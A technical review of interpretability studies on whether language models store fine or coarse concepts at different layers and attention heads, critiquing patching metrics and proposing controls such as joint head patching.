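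Three of Almeida and colleagues' other explanations for reversed pairs (storage in several layers, similar specificity, and a model that treats the two concepts as unrelated) would only bring the percentage closer to 50, so they would not produce the 22 percent for trees in Llama-2-7B. A consistent reversal needs a cause that affects many pairs in the same direction. Word frequency or differences in the contexts where the words appear in training could be such a cause, but trees are the category the frequency check left out.

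### An earlier study that found no progression

Before the 2026 study, *Beyond Individual Facts* (Burger, Hu and Le, 2024) looked for an order among the levels of a hierarchy and found none. It tested three versions of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Its two hierarchies were made of biological ranks, one going from the American crow up to all organisms with complex cells (Eukaryota) and the other starting from the domestic dog.

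They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 3,000 short facts for each rank. The facts for each broader rank excluded the narrower ranks below it, so the facts about vertebrates in the bird hierarchy left out birds. The researchers also collected facts about human organ systems and the systems of a car, which are parts of a whole and have no order from fine to coarse. They collected more than 122,000 facts in total, checked a sample of 850 by hand, and corrected three.

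To find the important layers, Burger and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that first adds random noise to the subject of a sentence. For a fact about crows, the noise makes the model less likely to complete the sentence correctly. The experimenter then restores the original output of an MLP at the subject's last token and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They traced only facts that the model completed correctly without noise. GPT-2-XL, the largest model, completed 20 to 23 percent of the facts correctly, or about 360 to 1,000 for each biological rank.

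The table shows which of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers had the largest average effect for each rank.

| Rank | Bird hierarchy | Peak layer | Dog hierarchy | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | American crow | 5 | Domestic dog | 16 |
| Genus | *Corvus* | 4 | *Canis* | 5 |
| Family | Corvidae | 16 | Caniformia (a suborder) | 15 |
| Order | Passeriformes | 5 | Carnivora | 15 |
| Class | Birds | 15 | Mammals | 15 |
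| Phylum | Other vertebrates and relatives | 15 | Other vertebrates and relatives | 5 |
| Kingdom | Other animals | 5 | Other animals | 5 |
| Domain | Other eukaryotes | 11 | Other eukaryotes | 11 |

The peak layer doesn't rise or fall steadily with coarseness. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is about 0.28 for birds and −0.50 for dogs. With only eight ranks, neither is significantly different from zero. The attention peaks showed no progression either. At the last token of the sentence, they were all between layers 27 and 31, where attention effects usually concentrate.

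However, a single peak is a fragile measure. Almost all the MLP peaks are at layers 4 to 5 or 15 to 16, so the curves may have two humps of similar height. If so, a small change could move the peak by ten layers. The effects were small, with maximum averages between 0.05 and 0.14 across the ranks, and their confidence intervals were very wide. Burger and colleagues note that the top few layers might still have some order. The centre of gravity in the 2026 study uses the top five layers, so it could reveal an order that the peaks don't show.

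### Similar layers for birds, dogs and cars

Burger and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation to compare the whole ranking of layers by importance. In GPT-2-XL, the MLP correlations averaged 0.82 between levels of the bird hierarchy and 0.76 between levels of the dog hierarchy. The correlation with a set of unrelated facts, mostly about people, places and companies, was only 0.11 for each hierarchy. The researchers conclude that related categories depend on similar layers, but that individual categories don't have distinct regions.

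The contrast is less informative than it looks. Birds and dogs had a correlation of 0.79, even without the two ranks they share, so the ranking of layers barely distinguishes the two hierarchies. Birds and car systems still had a correlation of 0.62. The facts about birds, dogs and cars all came from the same GPT prompts, with a limit of about 15 words, whereas the unrelated facts came from an older dataset, so part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.11 may reflect how the sentences were written.

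The results for the smaller models are no clearer. In GPT-2-Medium, the ranks within the bird hierarchy had a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between birds and cars was 0.91. In GPT-2-Large, the published value within a category is identical to its value with the unrelated facts for birds (0.51), dogs (0.34) and cars (0.60). This could be a copying error, but as printed, these values show no contrast.

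The two patching studies also measure different things. Burger and colleagues restored the output of MLPs, which is closer to what a layer contributes than the full residual stream that Almeida and colleagues replaced. But Burger and colleagues used noise, and Zhang and Nanda had found that noise produced a much clearer peak near layer 16 in GPT-2 XL than swapping subjects did. The peak for the unrelated facts was at layer 17, close to that peak.

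They also define coarseness differently. Their broad ranks cover a wider variety of things but don't necessarily use broad terms. For example, a fact in the group "other vertebrates" could be about a snake, which is no more abstract than a crow. The hypernyms in the 2026 study, by contrast, include words such as "dish". Both studies also test facts about the noun instead of its category. The missing progression in GPT-2 is therefore only weak evidence against a fine-first order in newer models, but it does show that a hierarchy can lack a visible order in the contributions of individual MLPs.

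### Where categories are easiest to separate

Another approach is to find the layer where the vectors form the clearest categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 40 models, using 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They grouped each model's word vectors automatically and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The input vectors, before any layer had processed them, already averaged about 0.45, and the best layer reached about 0.55. Much of the category information is therefore available before the first layer, and the layers add to it.

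Shani and colleagues also looked at typicality, the degree to which people consider something a good example of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, so they tested whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. They found only weak agreement with human ratings, with correlations below 0.2 in most models. The agreement was even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories than in the input vectors, so those layers preserved less of the structure within each category.

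This result doesn't show a fine-first order, because typicality isn't a level in a hierarchy. It resembles one in that distinctions among birds fade while the boundary between birds and furniture gets sharper. But a robin and a penguin are equally specific, and a model could lose the human ranking of which is more typical while still distinguishing them perfectly. The correlations are also weak, and they concern what the vectors contain, not what the model uses.

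Sobotka and colleagues looked for several levels of a hierarchy in a single layer. They grouped the vectors of their eight invented entities by similarity, using layer 8 of 16 in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The grouping reproduced the entire tree, from the pairs at the bottom to the broad division at the top. In the 12-layer, 160-million-parameter Pythia model, layer 8 gave an almost perfect tree. The method didn't recover the tree before the models had learned the facts, so the result wasn't an accident of the words or the grouping method. One layer can therefore contain every level of a small hierarchy. But the experiment doesn't compare layers, so the levels could still have emerged in different layers before layer 8.

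### When one number hides the shape

A single depth doesn't show how widely information is spread across layers. In earlier work on BERT, Tenney and colleagues reported both a centre of gravity for each task and how far its layer weights departed from an even spread. For some tasks about meaning, the weights were widely spread, and they couldn't tell whether this was because BERT represented these abstractions poorly or because such information is harder to localise in general. The concept study has no such measure. Its metric uses only the five strongest layers, so it assigns a depth to a concept with similar effects in 20 layers just as it does to one concentrated in five.

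de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the BERT experiments with a Dutch model and a multilingual one. They found that information was spread over different parts of the network even within a single task, identifying parts of speech. They suggest that combining layers may be more useful than selecting the best one.

A concept can also become prominent twice. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow features for categories of meaning through the layers, and found that some features from early layers reappeared in later ones. Bogdan saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy for single objects peaked early, declined, and rose again in the final layers. If a fine concept appears early and late while a coarse one appears once in between, the two have no simple order.

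The relation between two levels doesn't have a clear depth either. To test whether their probes could tell which of two words was broader, Diera and Scherp reversed each pair, so that dog–animal became animal–dog. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should do equally well both ways. But in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy differed by 0.24 between the two orders, and the best layer for the original pairs was often not the best for the reversed ones. They conclude that information about direction is spread unevenly across the network.

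### Learning broad categories first

Models seem to learn broad categories before fine ones during training, which may sound like the opposite of a fine-first order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by the name of a plant. After 20 passes through the data, the model distinguished animals from plants. It learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

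Their explanation starts from a table of which words can follow which contexts. They split this table into independent patterns, each with a strength σ. A broad contrast, such as animals against plants, affects many words and contexts, so it usually has a larger σ than a fine one. In a simplified version of training, the model learns pattern k rather suddenly at a time T that is inversely proportional to its strength:

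T(k) ∝ 1/σ(k)

A pattern that is twice as strong therefore takes half as long to learn. This simplified version adjusts the vectors for words and contexts directly, with no layers between them, so it can't predict which layer of a network will store a category. The trained transformer had only two layers in which to store both broad and fine categories. A model could learn "animal" first and later learn "dog" in the same layer, an earlier one or a later one.

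The coarse-to-fine order that Nava and Wyart found among the directions of word vectors isn't one of depth either. Diffusion language models have another possible order, across the steps in which they gradually refine noisy text. These steps are repeated runs of the network, not layers within it. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), probes identified a word's broad category of meaning 60 percent of the time at the first step and 62 percent at the last, while accuracy for the exact word rose only from 13 to 16 percent. Broad categories were easier to recover at every step, perhaps partly because there are far fewer of them to choose from.

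The layer that best separates a set of categories can change even after the model has mostly learned them. Shani and colleagues examined OLMo-7B at 57 points in its training. By step 100,000, its word groups had reached about 80 percent of their final agreement with human categories. Over the next 400,000 steps, agreement improved only gradually, but the layer that best separated the categories moved from 29 to 23. The study used the same 34 categories throughout, so their coarseness can't explain the shift.

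## Does inconsistency at head level show that storage is distributed?

Almeida and colleagues conclude that models distribute concepts across heads because patching one head at a time put fine concepts first in some of the 18 combinations of model and category and coarse concepts first in others. These results show that the order of two concepts varies, but whether storage is distributed depends on how many heads carry a single concept, which they didn't measure.

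The order of concepts across layers can be inconsistent without storage being distributed, and storage can be distributed without the order being inconsistent. Suppose that every concept sits in exactly one head. In one model, the head for "dish" is in layer 9 and the head for "food" is in layer 20, and in another model the positions are swapped. The order is then inconsistent across models, although no concept is distributed. A model could also use fifty heads for each concept and still have all the heads for "dish" in lower layers than the heads for "food". The order would then be consistent, although storage would be widely distributed.

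### How many heads carry one concept?

A measure of spread would start from the effects e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on that patching each head has for the same noun:

spread = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

The spread is roughly the number of heads that carry the effect. If one head raises "yellow" by 3 logits and the others do nothing, the spread is 3² / 3² = 1. If ten heads raise it by 0.3 logits each, the spread is 3² / (10 × 0.3²) = 9 / 0.9 = 10. If one head contributes 2 logits and ten others contribute 0.1 each, the spread is 9 / 4.1 ≈ 2.2, because one head contributes most of the total.

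The head experiment already measured an effect for every head and every prompt, so calculating the spread would need no new model runs. But negative effects cancel positive ones in the numerator, and using absolute sizes instead makes small random effects add up. In a model with 1,024 heads, a concept stored in a single head with an effect of 3 logits would have a spread of about 19 if every other head had a random effect of 0.01 logits. The calculation would therefore need a baseline, such as the effects of source nouns unrelated to "yellow".

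*Causality ≠ Invariance* describes how patching effects are distributed over heads in a different kind of task. It tested four models on prompts that gave examples of a relation, such as "apple" and "fruit", to be applied to a new word. Most heads had an average patching effect near zero and only a few had a measurable one, which would give a low spread. However, the two prompts in each patch differed only in whether their examples followed a consistent relation. The effects therefore show which heads transmit the relation to apply, and a model could use a few heads for that while using many others to recall that an apple is a fruit.

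### Why single-head patches can miss a shared concept

Distributed storage could still have contributed to the inconsistent results. Suppose patching all the relevant heads together would raise the logit for "yellow" by 3, the heads share this effect equally, and a head counts only if its effect is larger than 0.3. Five heads would each have an effect of 0.6 and count, but ten or more would each have an effect of 0.3 or less, so none would count and noise alone would determine the concept's centre of gravity.

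The number of heads at which a concept disappears depends on how Almeida and colleagues calculated the standard deviation in their threshold. They write that they calculated it "across models and categories", which could mean that they used one value for many prompts. The threshold would then be nearly fixed, as in this example. If each prompt instead has its own standard deviation, the threshold shrinks along with the effects. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, a concept shared equally by up to 26 heads would then pass the threshold at every one of them, but if 27 heads shared it, none would pass.

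A second problem is that unpatched heads can mask the effect of a patch. If ten heads copy a colour from the noun, patching one to carry yellow leaves nine still copying red from "cherry". If later layers respond only to a signal that most of the heads carry, the single patch has no effect, even though patching all ten would change the answer.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) saw this kind of failure with arithmetic word problems in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They took a head's output from a run in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reasoned step by step, and inserted it into a run in which the model answered directly. Patching one head at a time didn't shift the model's output meaningfully towards that of the reasoning run, but patching a selected group of heads together did.

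### What distribution doesn't explain

If single-head effects were too small to detect, the order of fine and coarse concepts should be random. Several of the reported orders are far too strong to be random, including the opposite orders for animals and food in Gemma-2-2B.

Some of the lopsided results could be due to chance, because all the hyponyms in a sub-hierarchy share one hypernym. If we apply the same rough correction for grouped pairs as in the layer results, the 49 food pairs count as about 18 independent ones and the 131 animal pairs as about 39. Even so, the coarse-first order has a p-value of about 0.02 for food in Gemma-2-2B and less than 0.001 for animals in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The fine-first order for animals in Gemma-2-2B is equally hard to attribute to chance.

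Something systematic must therefore produce one order in some cases and the reverse in others. The heads that matter for coarse and fine concepts may really lie at different depths, in an order that depends on the model and category. That would show where the heads are, but each concept could still depend on one head or on fifty. Alternatively, the order may come from how the head metric converts counts into a depth.

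### How concept size changes the head metric

Suppose that a concept has two hits (heads that pass the threshold) in layer 4, three in layer 10 and five in layer 20. The softmax weights are then about 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, and the centre of gravity is

4 × 0.042 + 10 × 0.114 + 20 × 0.844 ≈ 18.2

If every count doubles, to four, six and ten, the hits stay in the same layers and proportions, but the centre moves to 19.8. A plain weighted mean, which weights each layer by its share of the hits, would put the centre at 13.8 in both cases.

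A concept's count can double simply because it has more nouns. Almeida and colleagues' formula for a layer's count adds up the hits for all of a concept's nouns before the softmax step. (They also write that they average the centres of individual nouns, which doesn't fit this formula.) Hypernyms probably have more nouns than other concepts. The animal data contain 363 source prompts for 140 concepts, or about 2.6 per concept, but the 16 hypernyms have 8.2 direct hyponyms on average, and the instructions called for one prompt per hyponym. The averages for food are 4.8 prompts per concept and 6.1 direct hyponyms per hypernym, and for trees they are 5.7 and 7.5.

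This difference in size could produce strong orders in opposite directions. In the example above, the last of the three layers has the most hits, so the larger concept has a later centre. If the hypernym is the larger concept, the pair counts as fine-first. If the counts are instead five in layer 4, three in layer 10 and two in layer 20, the centre is 5.4, and doubling the counts moves it to 4.1. The hypernym then has the earlier centre, and the pair counts as coarse-first.

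| Hits in layers 4, 10 and 20 | Softmax centre | Centre with doubled counts | Plain weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

All the pairs in a category would tend to show the same order if their hits were concentrated at the same depth. Almeida and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to check whether this happened. The layer metric avoids the problem because it calculates a centre for each noun and then takes a simple average, so concept size would affect only the head-level results. That effect could help explain why coarse-first orders are much more common at head level, but not why coarse concepts come first at layer level for trees in Llama-2-7B.

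The same sharpening could explain part of the metric's sensitivity to the threshold. Lowering the threshold from three standard deviations to two lets more heads pass, which raises the counts and concentrates the weights in fewer layers. For trees in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between the two versions of the metric is only 0.49.

### What counts as one head

Patching one value vector affects more heads in some models than in others. In grouped-query attention, several heads share each value vector, and the models' published configurations show how many.

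| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Value vectors per layer | Heads per value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Almeida and colleagues mention that Mistral and the Gemma-2 models use this design, but they don't explain how they divided the value vectors among the heads. They intercepted the values in the value projection, the step that computes them, where each shared vector exists only once. In Gemma-2-2B, this step produces four vectors of 256 numbers for eight heads. If they patched the four vectors one at a time, each patch changed two heads. If they split the 1,024 numbers into eight equal pieces, each patch replaced half a vector. If they looked for eight vectors of 256 numbers,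 the last four didn't exist, so patching them would have done nothing.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, avoided the ambiguity in her experiments on Gemma-2-2B by using TransformerLens, a software library that copies the shared values separately for each head. This lets an experimenter patch one head without changing its neighbour.

Sharing values across heads makes models hard to compare, because a patch that changes one head in Llama-2-7B may change six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. But sharing alone can't explain why Gemma-2-2B has opposite orders for animals and food, since the division into heads is the same for both. At most, it would affect how many heads pass the threshold, and so how sharply the softmax step concentrates the weights.

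### Backup heads

A patch can also have a smaller effect than the head's own contribution, because later components compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They calculated a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the logit fell. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up for 0.3.

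They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, for many heads in the later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes later components did almost nothing, and sometimes they overcompensated, so that removing the head improved the model's prediction. If single-head effects on nouns are as erratic, a concept's centre of gravity could shift considerably depending on which few nouns represent it. But this noise would tend to move the share of fine-first pairs toward 50 percent, so it wouldn't produce the strong orders.

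Self-repair doesn't necessarily mean that a second head holds a copy of the information. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30 percent of it comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains.

When some attention heads are removed, others can compensate in two ways, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows for GPT-2 small. The model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence, and the researchers removed the three heads most responsible for copying the correct name. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, then raised that name's logit. Negative heads, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

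Single-head patching can find a dominant head despite such compensation. In the same kind of task, Munigety patched one head at a time in GPT-2 small, and one head in layer 9 recovered 102 percent of the difference between the two runs. Another head, in layer 10, had a clearly negative effect. This effect is closer to that of the negative heads in *Copy Suppression*, although Munigety calls it a backup head.

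Backup heads may also matter less in the concept study than in experiments that remove a head, because the study scores only the logit of "yellow". If a patch replaces some of the information about "cherry", backup heads might copy more of that information and restore the logit of "red", but the logit of "yellow" could stay almost the same. One could test this by holding the later components fixed during the patch and comparing the result with an ordinary patch.

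### Heads that test for a category

Some heads do have specialised roles that involve categories. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given a list of items followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers, called filter heads, consistently attended to the item that met the condition.

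They tested what these heads contain by patching query vectors, the vectors that determine what a head looks for:

1. In the source run, the model has to find the fruit in one list, and the experimenter saves the head's query vector at the last token.
2. In the destination run, the model has to find the vehicle in a different list, which also contains a fruit.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter repeats the second prompt with the saved query vector. The head now attends to the fruit in the new list.

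Patching one filter head was often too weak to change the model's answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the other filter heads and to backup mechanisms, which can counteract the patch. They therefore trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, to find a small group of heads that, when patched together, made the model choose the fruit. The mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2 percent of the total. Patching the query vectors of all 79 changed the answer to the intended item in 86 percent of cases.

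The same heads also worked for some other conditions. They scored 84 percent for finding a person with a given profession, 58 percent for finding a landmark in a given country, and 50 percent for finding a person of a given nationality, but only 4 percent for finding a word that rhymes. The heads therefore seem to specialise in selecting items by meaning across categories, and none appears to be specific to fruit.

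To test whether the model needs these heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped them from copying anything useful to the last token. They identified a separate group of heads for each task and compared the results with those for random heads, using only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly.

| Task | Filter heads | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
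| Find the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Find it in a multiple-choice question | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Find the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Find the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model depends on a small group of heads to pick out an item, but mostly uses other mechanisms to count and to check whether a match exists.

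Heads can specialise in testing for a category even if knowledge of the category is distributed. A filter head's query vector represents the test, such as "is this a fruit?", but the information that an apple is a fruit has to come from the apple's position. Sen Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by swapping two items' key vectors, which the head compares with its query. After the swap, the model chose the wrong item in 78 percent of cases, as if the items had exchanged categories. A head computes its keys from the residual stream, which combines the output of all the earlier layers. Dozens of heads and MLPs could therefore each supply part of the information that an apple is a fruit, and the filter heads would need only the sum.

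When the request came before the list, the model could skip this test at the end by checking each item while reading it and marking the matches in the items' own vectors. Patching the filter heads' queries then had almost no effect on the answer. The same category judgement can therefore rely on different components, depending on the order of the prompt.

Almeida and colleagues would have missed filter heads because they patched only value vectors. Their patches changed what a head copied from "cherry", but the category test in a filter head depends on queries and keys. Completing "The color of a cherry is" also doesn't require the model to choose between categories.

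### Different heads for objects, attributes and relations

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, found another kind of specialisation in two vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B. They asked the models more than 12,000 two-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. To test a head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

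The most helpful heads were often the same for different questions about attributes, such as colour and material, but differed from those for objects or relations. When Wang and colleagues removed the ten most helpful heads, LLaVA's average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 82.3 percent, compared with 84.6 percent when they removed ten random heads. InstructBLIP's average accuracy fell from 87.0 to 82.3 percent, with the largest drop on relations, from 88.6 to 77.8 percent. So a few heads matter more than most, but the models still answer most questions correctly without them.

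Objects, attributes and relations are not levels of a conceptual hierarchy, so these results don't show whether "food" and "dish" use different heads. The three heads that LLaVA shared across questions about objects were in layers 0, 11 and 26, so their average depth would be a poor summary of where they are.

### Heads that represent a concept but score low under patching

Patching can also fail to identify heads that represent a concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) looked for such heads in two Llama 3.1 models by comparing each head's outputs across prompts. The prompts gave examples of a relation, such as a word and its opposite or a word and its category ("table" and "furniture"). They were in different languages and were either open-ended or multiple-choice.

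A head received a high concept score if its outputs were similar for prompts about the same relation and different for prompts about different relations, regardless of format. Many heads with high concept scores had low patching scores. Adding more formats to the patching experiment didn't resolve this mismatch. For opposites, the 100 heads with the highest patching scores on English prompts overlapped by 89 percent with the top 100 when French and multiple-choice prompts were included.

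The follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared the two rankings in four models. The top 20 heads in each ranking shared between zero and four heads. The top 100 shared 28 in Llama 3.1 8B, where chance would give about ten, but only six in Llama 3.1 70B. The rankings are therefore related, at least in the smaller model, but their top heads mostly differ.

A head with a low patching score can still carry information that the model can use. In one test, the model was given a mixture of opposites and French translations and then had to respond to "salty". The researchers added up the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores on prompts about opposites and inserted the sum into the residual stream. This raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when the sum came from open-ended English prompts and by 35 points when it came from multiple-choice prompts. The sum from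 the heads with the highest patching scores raised it by 56 points with open-ended prompts, but with multiple-choice prompts it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format.

The heads that pass the threshold may therefore not be the ones that represent a noun's category. A head could encode that turmeric is a spice without affecting the logit of "yellow". But Opiełka and colleagues studied relations, such as the one between a word and its category, rather than particular categories such as "spice". Their results are a reason to doubt that a head with no measured effect lacks the concept, but they don't show which heads represent a noun's category.

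### Patching many heads at once

Almeida and colleagues identify patching several heads together as the missing experiment. Comparing joint patches with single-head patches would distinguish between possibilities that their results leave open. In the table, ten hypothetical heads together raise the logit for "yellow" by 3 in every case.

| What the ten heads contribute | Effect of each head alone | Sum of the ten effects | Effect of all ten together |
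|---|---|---|---|
| One head carries everything | 3 for one, 0 for the others | 3 | 3 |
| Each head carries a tenth | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each head carries a full copy, and one is enough | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Later layers respond only if all ten agree | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The second and third rows correspond to the two hypotheses that Almeida and colleagues compare. The measure of spread is 10 for both, so distinguishing them requires the joint patch, whose effect equals the sum of the single-patch effects in one case and a tenth of that sum in the other. In the last row, single patches have no effect, so the spread is undefined (zero divided by zero).

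A joint patch needs a control, since changing many heads at once could alter the output regardless of what they contain. Wessel provides an example in Gemma-2-2B, one of the six models in the concept study. The model had to continue patterns of arbitrary words that followed a rule, such as the third word repeating the first. It followed this rule in 99 percent of cases when given ten examples and in 1 percent when given none.

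She then recorded the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads on prompts with ten examples and patched them all at once into prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose to 56 percent. Patching random heads from outside the group left accuracy below 1 percent, so the effect depended on which heads she patched. Nine of the 16 heads mainly retrieve the answer word. Patching only those nine raised accuracy to 18 percent, so the full effect also required at least some of the other seven.

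Inserting activations at the same 16 heads raised accuracy from 8 to 73 percent on a second rule, that the third word repeats the second. The prompt was identical for both rules, so the difference in answers came entirely from the inserted activations. This is good evidence that a group of heads carried the rule. But 16 heads are only about 8 percent of the model's heads, and a rule for arbitrary words may involve different mechanisms from a noun's place in a hierarchy.

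Dura and colleagues used two other controls. When they inserted the heads' outputs from a different word problem, the model still moved towards step-by-step reasoning, but less than with outputs from the same problem. Inserting random numbers caused no comparable shift. The team also switched off the heads that had worked best together, and accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 65.6 percent to zero. Switching off a random set of heads lowered it to 37.5 percent, so part of the damage would have occurred with almost any heads. The experiment used only 32 problems, so these percentages represent 21, 0 and 12 correct answers.

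For concepts, the random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones. Otherwise, one group could have a larger effect only because its heads are at a depth where the model copies information from nouns. The experimenter should also select the heads with one set of nouns and test them with another. If the experimenter uses the same nouns for both, some heads will be selected because of chance effects on those nouns, and the joint patch will look more effective than it is.
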